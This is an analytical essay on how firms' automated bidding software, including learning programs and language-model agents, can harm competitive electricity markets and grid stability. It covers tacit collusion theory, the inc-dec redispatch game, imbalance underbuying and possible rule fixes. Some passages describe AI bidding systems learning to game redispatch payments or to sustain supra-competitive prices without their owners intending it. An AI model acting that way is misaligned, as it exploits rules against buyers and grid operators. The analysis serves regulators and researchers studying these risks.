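# How Firms' Autonomous Systems Can Act Against Fair Markets and Stable Power Grids

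## Private objectives, shared goods and how an electricity market works

Firms in many industries now let software make decisions that employees used to make, such as how to price a litre of petrol, how much electricity to offer from a power station in the next five minutes, and when to charge a battery. Such a program, called a firm-level system, acts for one firm in a market or on a grid, and the firm judges it by its own objective, usually profit. The public wants competition to keep prices down and the electricity grid not to fail. No single program is responsible for these results, which depend on the combined actions of all the programs and the people who still trade by hand. A system can therefore serve its owner well while competition weakens or the grid becomes less reliable.

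The problem is easier to see in electricity than in most trades, because the same bids set the price and determine which generators run, and supply has to match demand at every moment.

### From offers to a price

In many wholesale electricity markets, an operator runs an auction for each short period of the day. Each power plant offers a quantity of electricity and states the lowest price it will accept for it. The operator accepts the offers in order of price, starting with the lowest, until they cover demand. The last accepted offer sets the clearing price, which every accepted plant receives, including those that offered a lower price.

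Take three plants, each able to produce 100 megawatts (MW), and a demand of 180 MW for one hour. Running costs per megawatt-hour (MWh, one megawatt for one hour) are $10 at plant A, $40 at B and $50 at C, and each plant offers at cost. The operator takes 100 MW from A and 80 MW from B, and C stands idle. The price is $40, so buyers pay $7,200. A earns $3,000 above its running costs and B earns nothing above them. WattClarity, a website that analyses the Australian market, states the principle: the price is the cost of supplying the next unit of demand, which here would come from B. Prices can move fast under this rule. In a worked example with five generators, AEMC's *How the spot market works* has the price climb from $40 to $100 within a quarter of an hour as demand rises. (AEMC is the Australian Energy Market Commission, which writes the rules of the country's National Electricity Market.)

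The single price gives each plant a reason to offer at cost. A plant that does so still receives the market price when that price is higher. If it offers above cost and the market price falls between its cost and its offer, it loses a profitable sale. AEMC's *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion* says this argument holds as long as a generator can neither predict nor arrange its competitors' offers.

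An Australian generator divides its output among ten price bands. The band prices are fixed the evening before, but the generator can "rebid" by moving megawatts between bands until just before the operator calculates dispatch for the next five minutes. Rebidding has a legitimate use, which is to tell the operator about changes such as a boiler failure or a drop in wind. It also lets a firm change the price at which it offers some of its output after seeing the latest forecasts.

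### Full lines, redispatch and imbalance

Now suppose plant A is in the north, plants B and C and all the customers are in the south, and the line between the two regions can carry only 60 MW.

| Plant | Place | Cost per MWh | Output, no line limit | Output, 60 MW line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | $10 | 100 MW | 60 MW |
| B | South | $40 | 80 MW | 100 MW |
| C | South | $50 | 0 MW | 20 MW |

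This is congestion, which European Union law (EUR-Lex, 2024) defines as a situation in which the network cannot accommodate every request to trade between areas. One of the two ways markets deal with it is to set local prices. An extra megawatt would still cost $10 in the north, because A has capacity to spare, but $50 in the south, because the line is full and B is at its limit, so a market with local prices charges those two amounts. Australia sets a price for each region, and several markets in the United States set one for each point on the network.

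Germany and Great Britain instead clear the national market as if the line had no limit. The grid operator then corrects the result through redispatch, paying plants to produce more or less than they sold. In the example, A cuts its output by 40 MW while B and C each add 20 MW. Total output hardly changes and the congestion disappears, as the German grid operator 50Hertz explains. If every plant charges only its costs, redispatch costs $1,400 for the hour ($1,800 for the extra output in the south, less the $400 that A saves). Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) spends around £2 billion a year on balancing and may spend as much as £8 billion by 2030, according to its *Emergency Assistance* (2026). Over 60% of the cost comes from limits of this kind, typically when NESO pays wind farms in the north to switch off and other plants, usually in the south, to switch on.

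Firms also miss their own schedules. In Britain, according to Elexon's *The Electricity Trading Arrangements A Beginner’s Guide*, firms contract for each half hour in advance, and the contracts freeze when the half hour begins. Each firm later settles the difference between what it contracted and what meters show it produced or used. If B sold 80 MWh and a breakdown leaves it with 60, it must buy the missing 20, which costs $1,300 at an imbalance price of $65 per MWh. A firm with a surplus sells it at the imbalance price, which under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2195* (2017) may be positive, zero or negative. The payment is meant as an incentive. The European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E (2018), says settlement should ensure that firms "support the system's balance in an efficient way".

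Settlement happens later, but electricity supply and demand must balance continuously. The immediate measure of that balance is frequency, the number of cycles alternating current completes each second. Frequency falls when customers draw more power than plants supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. NESO's *Energy explained* compares the fall to a car slowing as it starts uphill, when the driver has to press the accelerator. Britain's target is 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz). NESO's *What is frequency?* gives the permitted range as 0.5 Hz either side of that target and the operator's own, stricter aim as 0.2 Hz. Automation benefits the public here because it responds much faster than a control-room engineer could. When a large plant fails, Britain's Dynamic Containment service responds within half a second.

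### Is a stable grid a public good?

Economists call a good strictly public if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. National defence is the usual example. Stable frequency is also a public good among the customers of one grid. The operator cannot supply one house at 50 Hz and its neighbour at 49, and one household's benefit from the steady frequency does not reduce anyone else's.

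Joskow and Tirole (2007), in *Reliability and competitive electricity markets*, argue that grid stability is a public good because of how grids fail. In a rolling blackout, the operator cuts off districts in turn, and any plant that still works is extremely valuable. In a collapse, automatic protection disconnects both plants and customers, so a working plant is worth almost nothing. On 14 August 2003, more than 50 million people in the eastern United States and Ontario lost power in such a collapse. Most of the plants under New York's grid operator went offline, even though the state had more capacity than it needed.

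Their model shows why firms acting separately will not pay to prevent this. To serve a load *d*, the operator schedules capacity (1 + *r*)*d*, where *r* is the reserve. A random share λ of the capacity turns out to work, and the grid collapses if λ(1 + *r*) < 1. A reserve of 10% therefore protects the grid as long as about 91% of the scheduled capacity works. Write *v* for the value of a unit of lost supply, *s* for the cost of keeping a unit of capacity ready, and *h* for the probability density of λ. When capacity is plentiful, the best reserve satisfies

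*h*(1/(1 + *r*)) · *v*/(1 + *r*)² = *s*.

The left side is the total benefit to all customers of the lower chance of collapse that one more unit of reserve brings. A firm with 1% of the demand would receive about 1% of that benefit but bear all of *s*. In the model, nobody contributes reserves, so the grid survives only when every scheduled plant works. Joskow and Tirole conclude that the operator has to buy reserves or require electricity retailers to buy them.

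The economist Lynne Kiesling rejects the label "public good" for network reliability. In *Is Network Reliability a Public Good?*, an essay in her newsletter Knowledge Problem, she argues that a user invests in reliability whenever its own benefit exceeds its cost, even if others benefit for free. Users who value reliability highly may therefore provide all that the rest would want. In a set of slides, she adds that a network can exclude anyone it does not connect, and that crowding reduces reliability. In a later essay, *Network Reliability as a Differentiated Product*, she classes reliability as a common-pool resource, which users share and can overuse.

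She is right about much of what customers mean by reliability. A hospital can buy a generator, and a factory can accept a discount for being cut off first. But the hospital's generator does little for the frequency of a national grid, and it is hard to think of a user large enough for its private benefit to cover the cost of a whole country's reserves. Refusing someone a connection also denies them electricity altogether, rather than rationing stability among connected users. The strict definition of a public good therefore fits stability in the narrow sense of a frequency near its target and no collapse, provided that the "public" means everyone on the grid.

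Fair prices are a shared good only in a loose sense. A seller can often give one customer a good price and refuse it to another. A lower price also moves money from sellers to buyers, whereas a steady frequency harms nobody on the grid. Fairness is still a shared goal, because all buyers in a single-price auction pay the same inflated price, and a single buyer rarely loses enough to justify policing the market.

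### Market power, collusion and rule exploitation

The competitive benchmark is the price or profit that would result if firms competed without coordinating, and it is the standard for judging whether a price is too high. A price above it is supra-competitive, whatever the cause.

The cause may be a single firm. In the auction without the line limit, B can ask for $49 instead of $40 and still undercut C and sell 80 MWh. B gains $720, and buyers pay $1,620 more. This ability to raise the price profitably on one's own is called market power. Full lines increase it. With only 60 MW arriving from the north, the south needs 120 MW from local plants and B can supply only 100, so C is sure to sell 20 MW at whatever price the rules allow. AEMC notes that congestion creates such regional market power for short periods. Fixed-price contracts reduce the incentive to use market power. If B had already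 sold its 80 MWh at a fixed $45, a higher auction price would not increase its revenue.

The example also shows that how competitive a market looks depends on the choice of benchmark price. The benchmark is $40 if firms are assumed to offer at cost, but just under $50 if each is assumed to use the market power it has on its own.

Collusion needs at least two firms. Suppose that B and C both ask for $200 and share the 80 MWh that A cannot supply. B then earns $6,400 above its costs. By asking for $199 it could supply the whole 80 MWh and earn $12,720, so it will stay at $200 only if it has a reason not to undercut C. In explicit collusion, the firms fix the price by agreement or communication, for example when their owners meet or exchange messages. In tacit collusion, there is no agreement. Each firm keeps its price up because it expects the other to answer a cut with cuts of its own, which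 would cost it more than it gained from an hour of undercutting. AEMC cites American credit-card companies, whose prices tended over time towards legal ceilings that did not bind them. The ceiling gave the companies a common price to aim for without communicating. How long such an arrangement lasts depends, among other things, on how often the firms interact and how well they can see each other's prices.

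Rule exploitation is a separate way to profit, in which a firm follows the letter of a market rule but defeats its purpose. The owner of plant A might sell 100 MWh, knowing that the line cannot carry it all, to collect a payment for withdrawing 40. A retailer might deliberately buy too little whenever it expects the imbalance price to fall below the market price, although imbalance settlement exists to make retailers buy as much as their customers use. A single firm can carry out either scheme alone. The market price may not change, because the cost can be added to grid charges instead.

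### The software that bids

Auto-bidding is software that sets or changes bids with little or no human intervention. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026) counts a program as auto-bidding even if it decides only one element, such as the timing, price or quantity. The software may follow a simple rule (charge the battery below $30, discharge above $120) or use elaborate forecasts. In Australia, auto-bidding software already makes most rebids for renewable plants and batteries. A bid that breaks the rules is the firm's breach, even when an outside supplier's program sent it.

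In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A bidding program tries an offer, receives a numerical reward such as the profit for that period, and shifts towards offers that have earned more. The designers choose the reward and the possible actions, but they do not write the strategy, and it may surprise them.

A language-model agent is built on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to generate text. A firm gives the agent a goal in ordinary words and tools such as a data feed and a way to place orders, and the agent acts over many steps. It can also write messages to people or other agents, and it often writes out its reasoning before it acts.

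These tools can strengthen competition. AEMC expects them to make trading decisions faster, cheaper and more consistent. It also observes that auto-bidding lowers the barrier for new generators, which would otherwise need staff for complicated bidding decisions. The owner of a small battery may have to revise its offers many times a day to cover its costs, and can hardly afford a trading desk to do so. Each plant that enters the market because of auto-bidding leaves B and C with less room to raise the price.

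### Three sources of divergence

A firm-level system may do harm because it does what its firm wants, and the firm's aims conflict with the public interest. A program that rebids plant B to $49 because its owner asked for the highest profit is an example. The software has no fault to repair, so only rules, penalties or more competition will change the result.

A system can also use unintended means, pursuing the measure its firm assigned in a way the firm did not intend. For example, a firm might train a program to raise plant A's revenue, expecting it to improve the output forecasts. Because redispatch payments count as revenue, the program learns to sell power that the line cannot carry. The firm might have forbidden this had anyone thought of it, but it might not stop the practice after finding out, because the payments bring in money.

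Systems that are each harmless alone can also cause harm when they interact. Suppose 50,000 home batteries start charging when the price drops below the same threshold. Each draws 5 kilowatts, about as much as a large oven and hob, and together they add 250 MW within seconds, more than the entire demand in the three-plant auction. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. They call an effect "emergent" only if nobody could deduce it from the parts taken individually. The battery surge could do damage without being emergent in this sense, because anyone who knew the number of batteries and their shared threshold could predict it.

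The sources can combine. Two learning programs that drift to a price of $200 may be giving their owners the profit they want, but in a way that neither owner chose and neither program could have managed alone. An inspector who examined only one of the programs might find just that it had learned what was profitable.

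## Theory of collusion without agreement

If plants B and C competed in only one auction, B would undercut the shared price of $200, and C would have no reason to ask for it. But they compete again in the next auction and in thousands after it. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which firms set prices in every period and can base them on what the others charged before.

### When a threat is enough

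Suppose two firms sell in the same market, with no known last period. Each earns 10 per period while both keep the price high. A firm that undercuts the other earns 15 for one period, and each earns 6 when both compete. The firms follow a rule that the economist James Friedman analysed in 1971: charge the high price until someone undercuts it, then compete for ever.

Whether the rule holds depends on how much the firms care about later profits. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit that arrives next period. At an interest rate *R* per period, it equals 1/(1 + *R*). Write *K* for the collusive profit, *D* for the profit from deviating and *N* for the competitive profit. A firm that keeps to the high price earns *K* + δ*K* + δ²*K* + …, which adds up to *K*/(1 − δ). A firm that undercuts earns *D* once and *N* in every later period. It will keep to the high price if

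*K*/(1 − δ) ≥ *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (*D* − *K*)/(*D* − *N*).

With the profits above, the threshold discount factor is (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9, or about 0.56. Undercutting earns 5 extra immediately and costs 4 in every later period, and at the threshold the gain equals the loss. Undercutting is therefore worthwhile only if the interest rate exceeds 80% per period. Plant B earns $12,720 by undercutting, $6,400 by sharing and about $720 by competing just below C's cost, so its threshold is 0.53.

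In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) name two requirements for such a threat. Retaliation must cost a firm enough to deter it from deviating, and the other firms must find it in their own interest to retaliate. Friedman's rule meets the second requirement because competing is each firm's best response when the others compete. A price war that pushes profits below the competitive level would deter more, but the firms would then need a reason to bear their own losses.

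The condition establishes when collusion is possible but does not predict when it will happen. Competing in every period remains an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no firm gains by changing only its own) however patient the firms are. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) examines a game with two firms and three prices, in which each firm reacts only to the last pair of prices. Across all discount factors, the game has 101 equilibria, of which 28 are competitive, 48 partly collusive and 25 fully collusive. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory explains little about how firms that cannot talk settle on one equilibrium.

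### What moves the threshold

Ivaldi and colleagues start from a simpler case, in which two firms sell an identical product, competition drives profits to zero and a firm that undercuts takes the whole market. *K* is then half of *D*, *N* is zero and the threshold is 1/2. They change one feature at a time:

| Change to the simple case | Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
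| *n* equal firms | 1 − 1/*n* | 3 firms: 0.67 |
| Firms can change prices only every *T* periods | (1/2)^(1/*T*) | 12 periods: 0.94 |
| In each later period, an entrant wipes out profits with probability *e* | 1/(2 − *e*) | *e* = 0.25: 0.57 |
| Firms cannot see price cuts, and demand vanishes with probability *m* | 1/(2(1 − *m*)) | *m* = 0.2: 0.63 |
| Demand is randomly higher or lower by a share *s* | (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s*) | *s* = 0.5: 0.60 |
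| Demand responds less to price | 1/2 | No change |

Collusion is harder with more firms because each has a smaller share of the market to protect and more to gain by taking its rivals' shares. Frequent price changes make collusion easier because firms can retaliate sooner. Inelastic demand, meaning that customers buy nearly as much when the price rises, does not change the threshold for collusion because it scales the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment equally. But it raises the most profitable collusive price, which makes collusion more profitable for firms and more harmful to buyers.

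Imperfect observation can make price wars part of collusion. In the model behind the fourth row, each firm sees only its own sales, so a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. If it always assumed that demand had vanished, the rival could cheat freely. The firms therefore start a price war after every period without sales, even when nobody has cheated, and later return to the high price. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a one-in-five chance that demand vanishes, a two-period price war is long enough to deter cheating. An occasional collapse in prices is therefore poor evidence that firms are competing.

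Electricity has most of the features that favour collusion. Megawatt-hours are interchangeable, and consumers hardly react to the wholesale price. New plants are expensive to build and can take more than three years to start operating. AEMC calculates that the ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the electricity in Australia's National Electricity Market in 2023. It also counts 288 interactions between competitors a day, up from 48 before settlement moved from half-hour to five-minute intervals in 2021. The market operator publishes so much data on network limits that commercial software can almost work out what each competitor will produce for the rest of the day.

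At a yearly interest rate of 10%, the discount factor over five minutes is above 0.999999. Collusion among ten firms requires only 0.9, and among a thousand only 0.999. Impatience is therefore no obstacle to collusion in such a market. The remaining difficulties are finding a common price and noticing which firms depart from it, and software that reads data quickly could matter most here. AEMC describes a way to start in which each generator moves a small part of its output, say a tenth, from its low price bands to higher ones, and loses little if the others do not follow.

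Some features of electricity markets make collusion harder. Demand swings over the day, which makes undercutting most tempting at the peak. Fixed-price contracts offer some protection, although AEMC expects it to weaken as old contracts expire and new ones reflect the higher price. Programs also may not find a collusive equilibrium even when one exists. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) models procurement auctions in which bidders all gain if they all inflate their bids, but a single honest bid wins the contract. Learning programs mostly failed to coordinate in these auctions.

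### High prices without threats

The high prices described so far have depended on somebody's readiness to punish. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high even if neither seller's program contains a threat. In its model, two sellers with no costs face a buyer who always buys one unit from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 1. A monopolist would charge 1, while competition in a single round would push the price almost to zero.

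The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret here is how much more a firm would have earned by charging the best single price in every round, given what its rivals did. An algorithm has no regret if this shortfall, averaged over all rounds, shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does. Many standard learning methods meet that test, which seems like a minimum standard of competence. The second seller draws its price from the same distribution in every round, regardless of what happens in the market.

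Suppose the second seller draws its price uniformly between 0 and 1. If the first seller charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at a price of 0.5. The algorithm learns to charge about 0.5 and earns 0.25 per round. The second seller wins the other half of the rounds at an average price of 0.25 and earns 0.125 per round. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

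A better distribution makes the probability of a price above *p* roughly 0.37/*p*, for *p* from 0.37 to nearly 1. The first seller then earns about the same at any price in that range, so a tiny adjustment makes the highest one its best choice. Each seller earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed this result for up to 200 price levels. Their general proof establishes a much smaller fraction of the monopoly price.

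Any strategy that earns the second seller at least as much as the uniform draw leads to high prices, so the seller does not need a sophisticated one. The first seller always gains too. If the second earns *c* per round on average, it must charge *c*/2 or more in at least a share *c*/2 of the rounds. The first could then have earned at least *c*²/8 per round by always charging *c*/2, and a no-regret algorithm does about as well. If the first seller's algorithm meets the stricter standard of no "swap regret", meaning that it could not have gained by replacing each price it used with another, some fixed price distribution for the second seller makes the pair an approximate equilibrium, in which neither seller can gain much by switching to any other algorithm.

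The algorithm's response to a price cut could still be seen as a threat. The second seller could take nearly the whole market today by always charging slightly less than the first, but it doesn't because the algorithm would lower its price in response. As in the repeated game, a price cut would raise the second seller's profit now but reduce it later. But the algorithm lowers its price only because a lower price earns more after the second seller's cut, and any competitor would do the same. A law against threats could hardly forbid that reaction without also forbidding competition.

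The result depends on both sellers' algorithms. Prices become competitive if both sellers use algorithms without swap regret, or if both use "mean-based" no-regret algorithms, a common kind that rarely picks prices that would have done poorly on average against the rival's past behaviour. The proof for mean-based algorithms gives little practical assurance, because its upper bound on the time this takes exceeds 10⁷⁸ rounds with only twenty price levels, though actual convergence may be much faster. The model assumes that demand is constant and that sellers can see each other's full price distributions.

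### Software as a commitment, and the shared supplier

The fixed distribution is profitable only if the second seller stays with it while the first one learns. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore treat deploying an algorithm as a commitment, at least for a short time. An algorithm can also commit its owner to a threat. Suppose C's software matches any price cut in the next five-minute interval, and B's owner has worked this out from past bids. B can then gain from undercutting for five minutes at most. A human trader might miss the cut or hesitate to match it, but the software matches every cut until somebody changes it. AEMC expects this consistency to make competitors more confident about what a rival will do. The commitment is weaker if the owner would readily change the code.

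A shared software supplier can link B and C in several ways. It may pool their confidential data, giving each program better information about the other plant than the market provides. In the earlier model, this makes secret price cuts visible and the price wars unnecessary. The supplier may also set both plants' bids to maximise their joint profit. A single program that bids $200 for both gains nothing by undercutting itself, so the condition on the discount factor no longer applies. Even without pooled data, a supplier whose fees depend on its customers' profits has a motive to design software that does not start price wars among them.

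If the supplier only recommends prices, however, B's owner is still tempted to undercut, because it can override the recommendation and collect the $12,720. The software therefore links competitors' prices only if they share a supplier, and only to the extent that they follow its recommendations. An industry report that AEMC cites counted 15 providers of automatic bidding in Australia in 2021, which suggests that no single company then linked the whole market, although a few large plants with the same provider might be enough.

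### What counts as collusion

The economist Joseph Harrington holds that collusion requires a "reward-punishment scheme" that gives firms a reason to keep prices high, a definition Calvano and colleagues adopted for their 2020 simulations of pricing programs. This requirement distinguishes profitable restraint from bad pricing. AEMC lists the pricing of a textbook on Amazon, *The Making of a Fly*, as a case of algorithmic collusion. One seller's program charged 1.27 times the average price of its competitors, and another's charged 0.9983 times the lowest. Each round of adjustments raised the price by about 27%, until it reached $23 million in 2011. Under Harrington's definition, this was a blunder rather than collusion, because neither program rewarded or punished anything.

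*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) turns the same view into a formal test. For their conduct to count as collusion, the firms must follow a common path, with a punishment path for each firm that leaves it, and a third party, such as the customers, must end up worse off than under competition.

Pricing programs can appear to punish a rival's price cut when they are not doing so. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) examined 1,024 pairs of simulated pricing programs after training had ended. When one program was forced to undercut the other for one period, the other usually lowered its price, and both prices then recovered. The cut did not raise the first program's profit in 92% of pairs. But a forced price increase usually set off the same response, and the best planned series of deviations would have raised a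 program's profit by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because the programs had never tried these more profitable moves. By the strict definition, the pairs were not colluding, yet their prices were about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Results like these are the main argument for looking at outcomes instead. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition to cover strategies without explicit threats. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) proposes tests based on outcomes or mechanisms, a safe harbour for algorithms that pass, and closer scrutiny of shared suppliers. Buyers lose as much from an accidental high price as from an enforced one. But a test of price alone would also catch plant B when it bids $49 on its own.

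The mechanism matters most for the choice of remedy, since penalizing retaliation has no effect on programs that do not retaliate. It therefore seems clearer to reserve "tacit collusion" for prices sustained by expected retaliation and to call other high prices supra-competitive. The learning seller and its unresponsive rival fit neither category well, because only the rival's restraint depends on how the other seller reacts.

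### What the law can reach

Competition law usually starts from a different question, which is whether the firms agreed. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, as requiring an express agreement through overt communication. That reading is strict, since courts can also infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence. Matching prices alone, however, do not establish one.

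British law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms that restrict competition. *AI and collusion* (2026), a statement by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), applies this prohibition to several kinds of software. Two online poster sellers clearly broke the law by agreeing not to undercut each other and using pricing software to carry out the agreement, as the CMA found in 2016. Competitors who exchange confidential information through a common software supplier may also break it, even if they never speak to each other, and the supplier may be liable too. The prohibition is harder to apply to separate programs that follow each other's prices and punish price cuts. Their conduct must amount to an agreement or concerted practice, which is difficult to show if each firm merely bought a program and set it to seek profit.

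The CMA can also use a market investigation to remedy the effects of coordination without first proving a common understanding, tacit or explicit. This approach fits the theory better because it does not depend on finding a threat or a message.

Australia's position is less certain. AEMC reports a 2021 legal analysis by J. Chan, who argues that Australian competition law does not prohibit algorithmic collusion in the electricity market. Chan would extend the ban on concerted practices to firms that knew of the conduct and took no reasonable steps to prevent it, and would use economic analysis of the results as part of the proof. The electricity rules prohibit false or misleading bids, but they allow a generator to rebid based on its own subjective expectations, so a rebid that helps keep the price high can be truthful.

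## Theory of how profitable bids and automatic responses can strain a grid

A firm can profit by straining the grid even if its competitors do not hold back. AEMC warns that bidding software might learn to profit by pushing the power system "to the edges of its operating envelope", the limits within which the operator can run it safely. This could happen if firms sell power that a line cannot carry, if they leave the operator to cover their customers' demand, or if thousands of devices react to the same price at once.

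### Selling power that the line cannot carry

Suppose a country has a single electricity price and all its customers are in the south, where they use 500 MW. Northern plants can supply 300 MW at a cost of €20 per MWh, southern plants can supply as much as needed at €40, and the line between the regions carries at most 200 MW. Another northern plant can supply 100 MW at €45. If every plant offers at cost, the auction clears at €40 and the €45 plant does not run.

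The auction has scheduled 300 MW on a 200 MW line, so the operator has to redispatch. Some countries do this through a second market, in which southern plants offer extra output and northern plants bid to buy back power they have sold. A northern plant will pay up to its running cost to buy back a megawatt-hour, because it saves the fuel. Here the last plants to cut output save €20 per megawatt-hour, which becomes the local price in the north.

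The owner of the €45 plant can foresee this and offer its 100 MW in the main auction at €20, far below cost. It sells the power at €40, buys it back at €20, and earns €2,000 an hour without producing any.

| | Plant offers at its cost, €45 | Plant offers at €20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in the auction, north and south | 300 MW and 200 MW | 400 MW and 100 MW |
| Overload on the line before redispatch | 100 MW | 200 MW |
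| Cost of redispatch | €2,000 | €4,000 |
| Actual output, north and south | 200 MW and 300 MW | 200 MW and 300 MW |

The plant's profit equals the increase in the operator's bill, which customers eventually pay. Hirth and Schlecht (2020), in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, analyse this strategy, known as the increase-decrease or "inc-dec" game. They trace it to the inconsistency of combining a market that has one price for the whole zone with a second market that has local prices.

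Hirth and Schlecht also show that the strategy doesn't require market power, contrary to what others had claimed. In the example, the plant's 100 MW changes neither price. If a hundred owners each had one megawatt instead, each would gain €20 an hour from the same bid, and together they would add the same 100 MW to the overload. Market power does make the strategy more profitable, since a firm that can push the local price down to zero doubles its gain. Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, cites researchers who think that gaming would be a much smaller problem in practice without local market power.

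Trading on a price difference usually helps because it moves goods to where they are scarce and brings prices closer together. In this case, no power moves and neither price changes.

If the operator can always make the larger correction, the final flows are also the same with and without the game, which then costs money but does not strain the grid. But suppose that southern plants can add only 150 MW at short notice because the rest need hours to start. The operator could then correct the honest schedule, but with the gamed one it would have to cut off 50 MW of customers. Holmberg describes this as the main danger to reliability, because the operator has fewer options in real time than it had the day before.

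Over time the game also attracts investment to the wrong place, because a plant with high costs earns more in the north, where it never runs, than in the south, where the grid needs it.

### What the result depends on

Holmberg assumes that firms know all costs and demand in advance. A real firm cannot be sure that the line will fill. If the line stays clear, the €45 plant may have to produce at a loss of €5 per MWh. If the probability of congestion is *q*, the strategy is profitable on average when 20*q* > 5(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 20%. Lines that fill on most windy days easily meet that condition. *Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets* (Eicke, Hirth and colleagues, 2025) adds uncertainty to a formal model with a limited number of plants that do not know each other's costs. It finds that gaming remains rational even with strong competition and uncertain network limits.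 None of the seven variations tested eliminated gaming entirely.

The amount of capacity in the north matters more. If northern plants could supply 600 MW instead of 400, their offers at €20 would cover all demand and the national price would fall to €20. The northern plants would then gain nothing from buying back. Southern plants would sell nothing in the auction and wait for the operator to call them at €40. This is harmless in Holmberg's model, because producers earn what they would with local prices. But the operator would still have to correct 300 MW, and a southern plant with market power could charge much more than €40.

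Consumers can also profit this way. In the second case, a southern factory that needs 20 MW could buy 50 MW at €20, sell 30 MW back at €40 as a "demand reduction" and make €600 an hour. In the first case, a wind farm could sell 100 MW when it expects enough wind for 60, then buy back the other 40 at the low local price. Both strategies are hard to detect because an outsider can't easily tell how much power the factory needed or how much the wind farm could have produced. The same incentive arises whenever the main auction leaves out a limit that the operator must respect later, such as the need for plants that can control voltage.

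### Rules that would remove the incentive

Several rule changes would reduce or remove the plant's €2,000. Holmberg discusses all the changes in the table below, which applies them to the example.

| Rule | Plant's hourly result | Main cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A separate price for north and south | €0, since it no longer sells | Thinner trade in long-term contracts, riskier investment, and regions that lose out |
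| Plants must take part in redispatch and hand over the running costs they save | Loss of €500 | The regulator has to know each plant's costs |
| Plants buy back at the auction price | €0 | Cheap northern plants would lose by standing down, so the operator must compel them |
| A €15 charge per MWh produced in the north | €500 | The charge is harmful whenever the line is clear |

Separate prices deal with the cause. Southern customers in the example would pay €20,000 an hour, compared with €24,000 under a single price with firms playing the inc-dec game. The operator would collect €4,000 an hour from the price difference across the line, which it could return to those customers. Holmberg proves for his model that when firms play the game, every consumer gains from the change to separate prices. All the liberalised markets in the United States have moved to local prices, partly for this reason,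 but European governments have been reluctant to let prices differ within a country.

Germany and Austria use the second rule, payment based on costs. This works well for a gas plant, because a regulator can estimate its fuel costs, but badly for a factory or a battery, because only the owner knows what standing down costs. Neon, a consultancy helping two German grid operators with compensation rules, says a market would solve this problem but invite gaming. Holmberg cites an estimate by Hirth and others that gaming would increase German redispatch volumes by 300 to 700% if the country switched to a market.

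The operator can also buy southern output before the auction opens. In the example, it would need just over 100 MW, at a premium of €20 per MWh. Together with the 400 MW in the north, this would cover all demand with offers at €20 or less, so the national price would fall from €40 to €20. The total bill, including redispatch and the premium, would drop from €24,000 to about €16,000. But buying only 90 MW would leave the price at €40. Real cost curves rise more gradually, but the operator would still have to judge the amount well.

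### Leaving demand uncovered

Redispatch gaming needs a full line, but a firm can exploit imbalance settlement anywhere on the grid.

Suppose a retailer's customers will use 500 MWh in the next hour. The market price is €90 per MWh, but the retailer expects an imbalance price of €70, so it buys only 450 MWh. The operator's reserves supply the other 50 MWh, and the retailer pays €70 for each, saving €1,000. If twenty retailers do the same, they leave a gap of 1,000 MW. This kind of underbuying was suspected in the German imbalances of June 2019.

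A low imbalance price often means that the grid has too much power, in which case a retailer that buys too little helps to restore the balance. Buying too little does harm when the price is low even though power is short. How large the shortfall can grow before the incentive disappears depends on how the price is calculated. Suppose the first megawatt of reserve energy costs €70 and each further 100 MW adds €2. If the imbalance price equals the cost of the last megawatt used, it reaches €90 at a shortfall of 1,000 MW, and the incentive disappears. If it equals the average cost of all the reserve energy used, it reaches €90 only at a shortfall of 2,000 MW, when the last megawatt costs €110.

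Even the first formula is incomplete, because reserves are meant for emergencies. If retailers have bought 20,000 MW and the operator has scheduled 10% more, Joskow and Tirole's model implies that 91% of capacity has to work to prevent a collapse. If customers actually use 21,000 MW, that share rises to more than 95%. An operator that makes its own demand forecast can predict the gap and schedule more capacity, but the retailers that caused the gap pay only a small part of the cost.

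Holmberg describes a version of this for producers. The day-ahead market balances supply and demand only on average over each delivery period. If demand rises during an hour, power is cheap in the first minutes and expensive in the last. A plant that can reduce output quickly but not increase it can sell for the whole hour at the average price and buy back power for the cheap minutes. Holmberg estimates that such trades are limited to about 5% of output, because output rarely rises by more than that within an hour. Delivery periods of 15 minutes reduce the opportunity further, but they make the auction harder to run and may reduce trading in each period.

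The simplest way to discourage deliberate shortfalls is to set a very high imbalance price when reserves run low. If that price has a one-in-ten chance of being €500 per MWh and is €70 otherwise, it averages €113, so firms no longer profit from buying too little at a market price of €90. They profit from buying too much instead, although a surplus is usually less dangerous. The high price also puts honest firms at risk. A retailer that misjudges the weather and is 50 MWh short when the imbalance price is €500 loses €20,500 compared with buying that electricity in the market.

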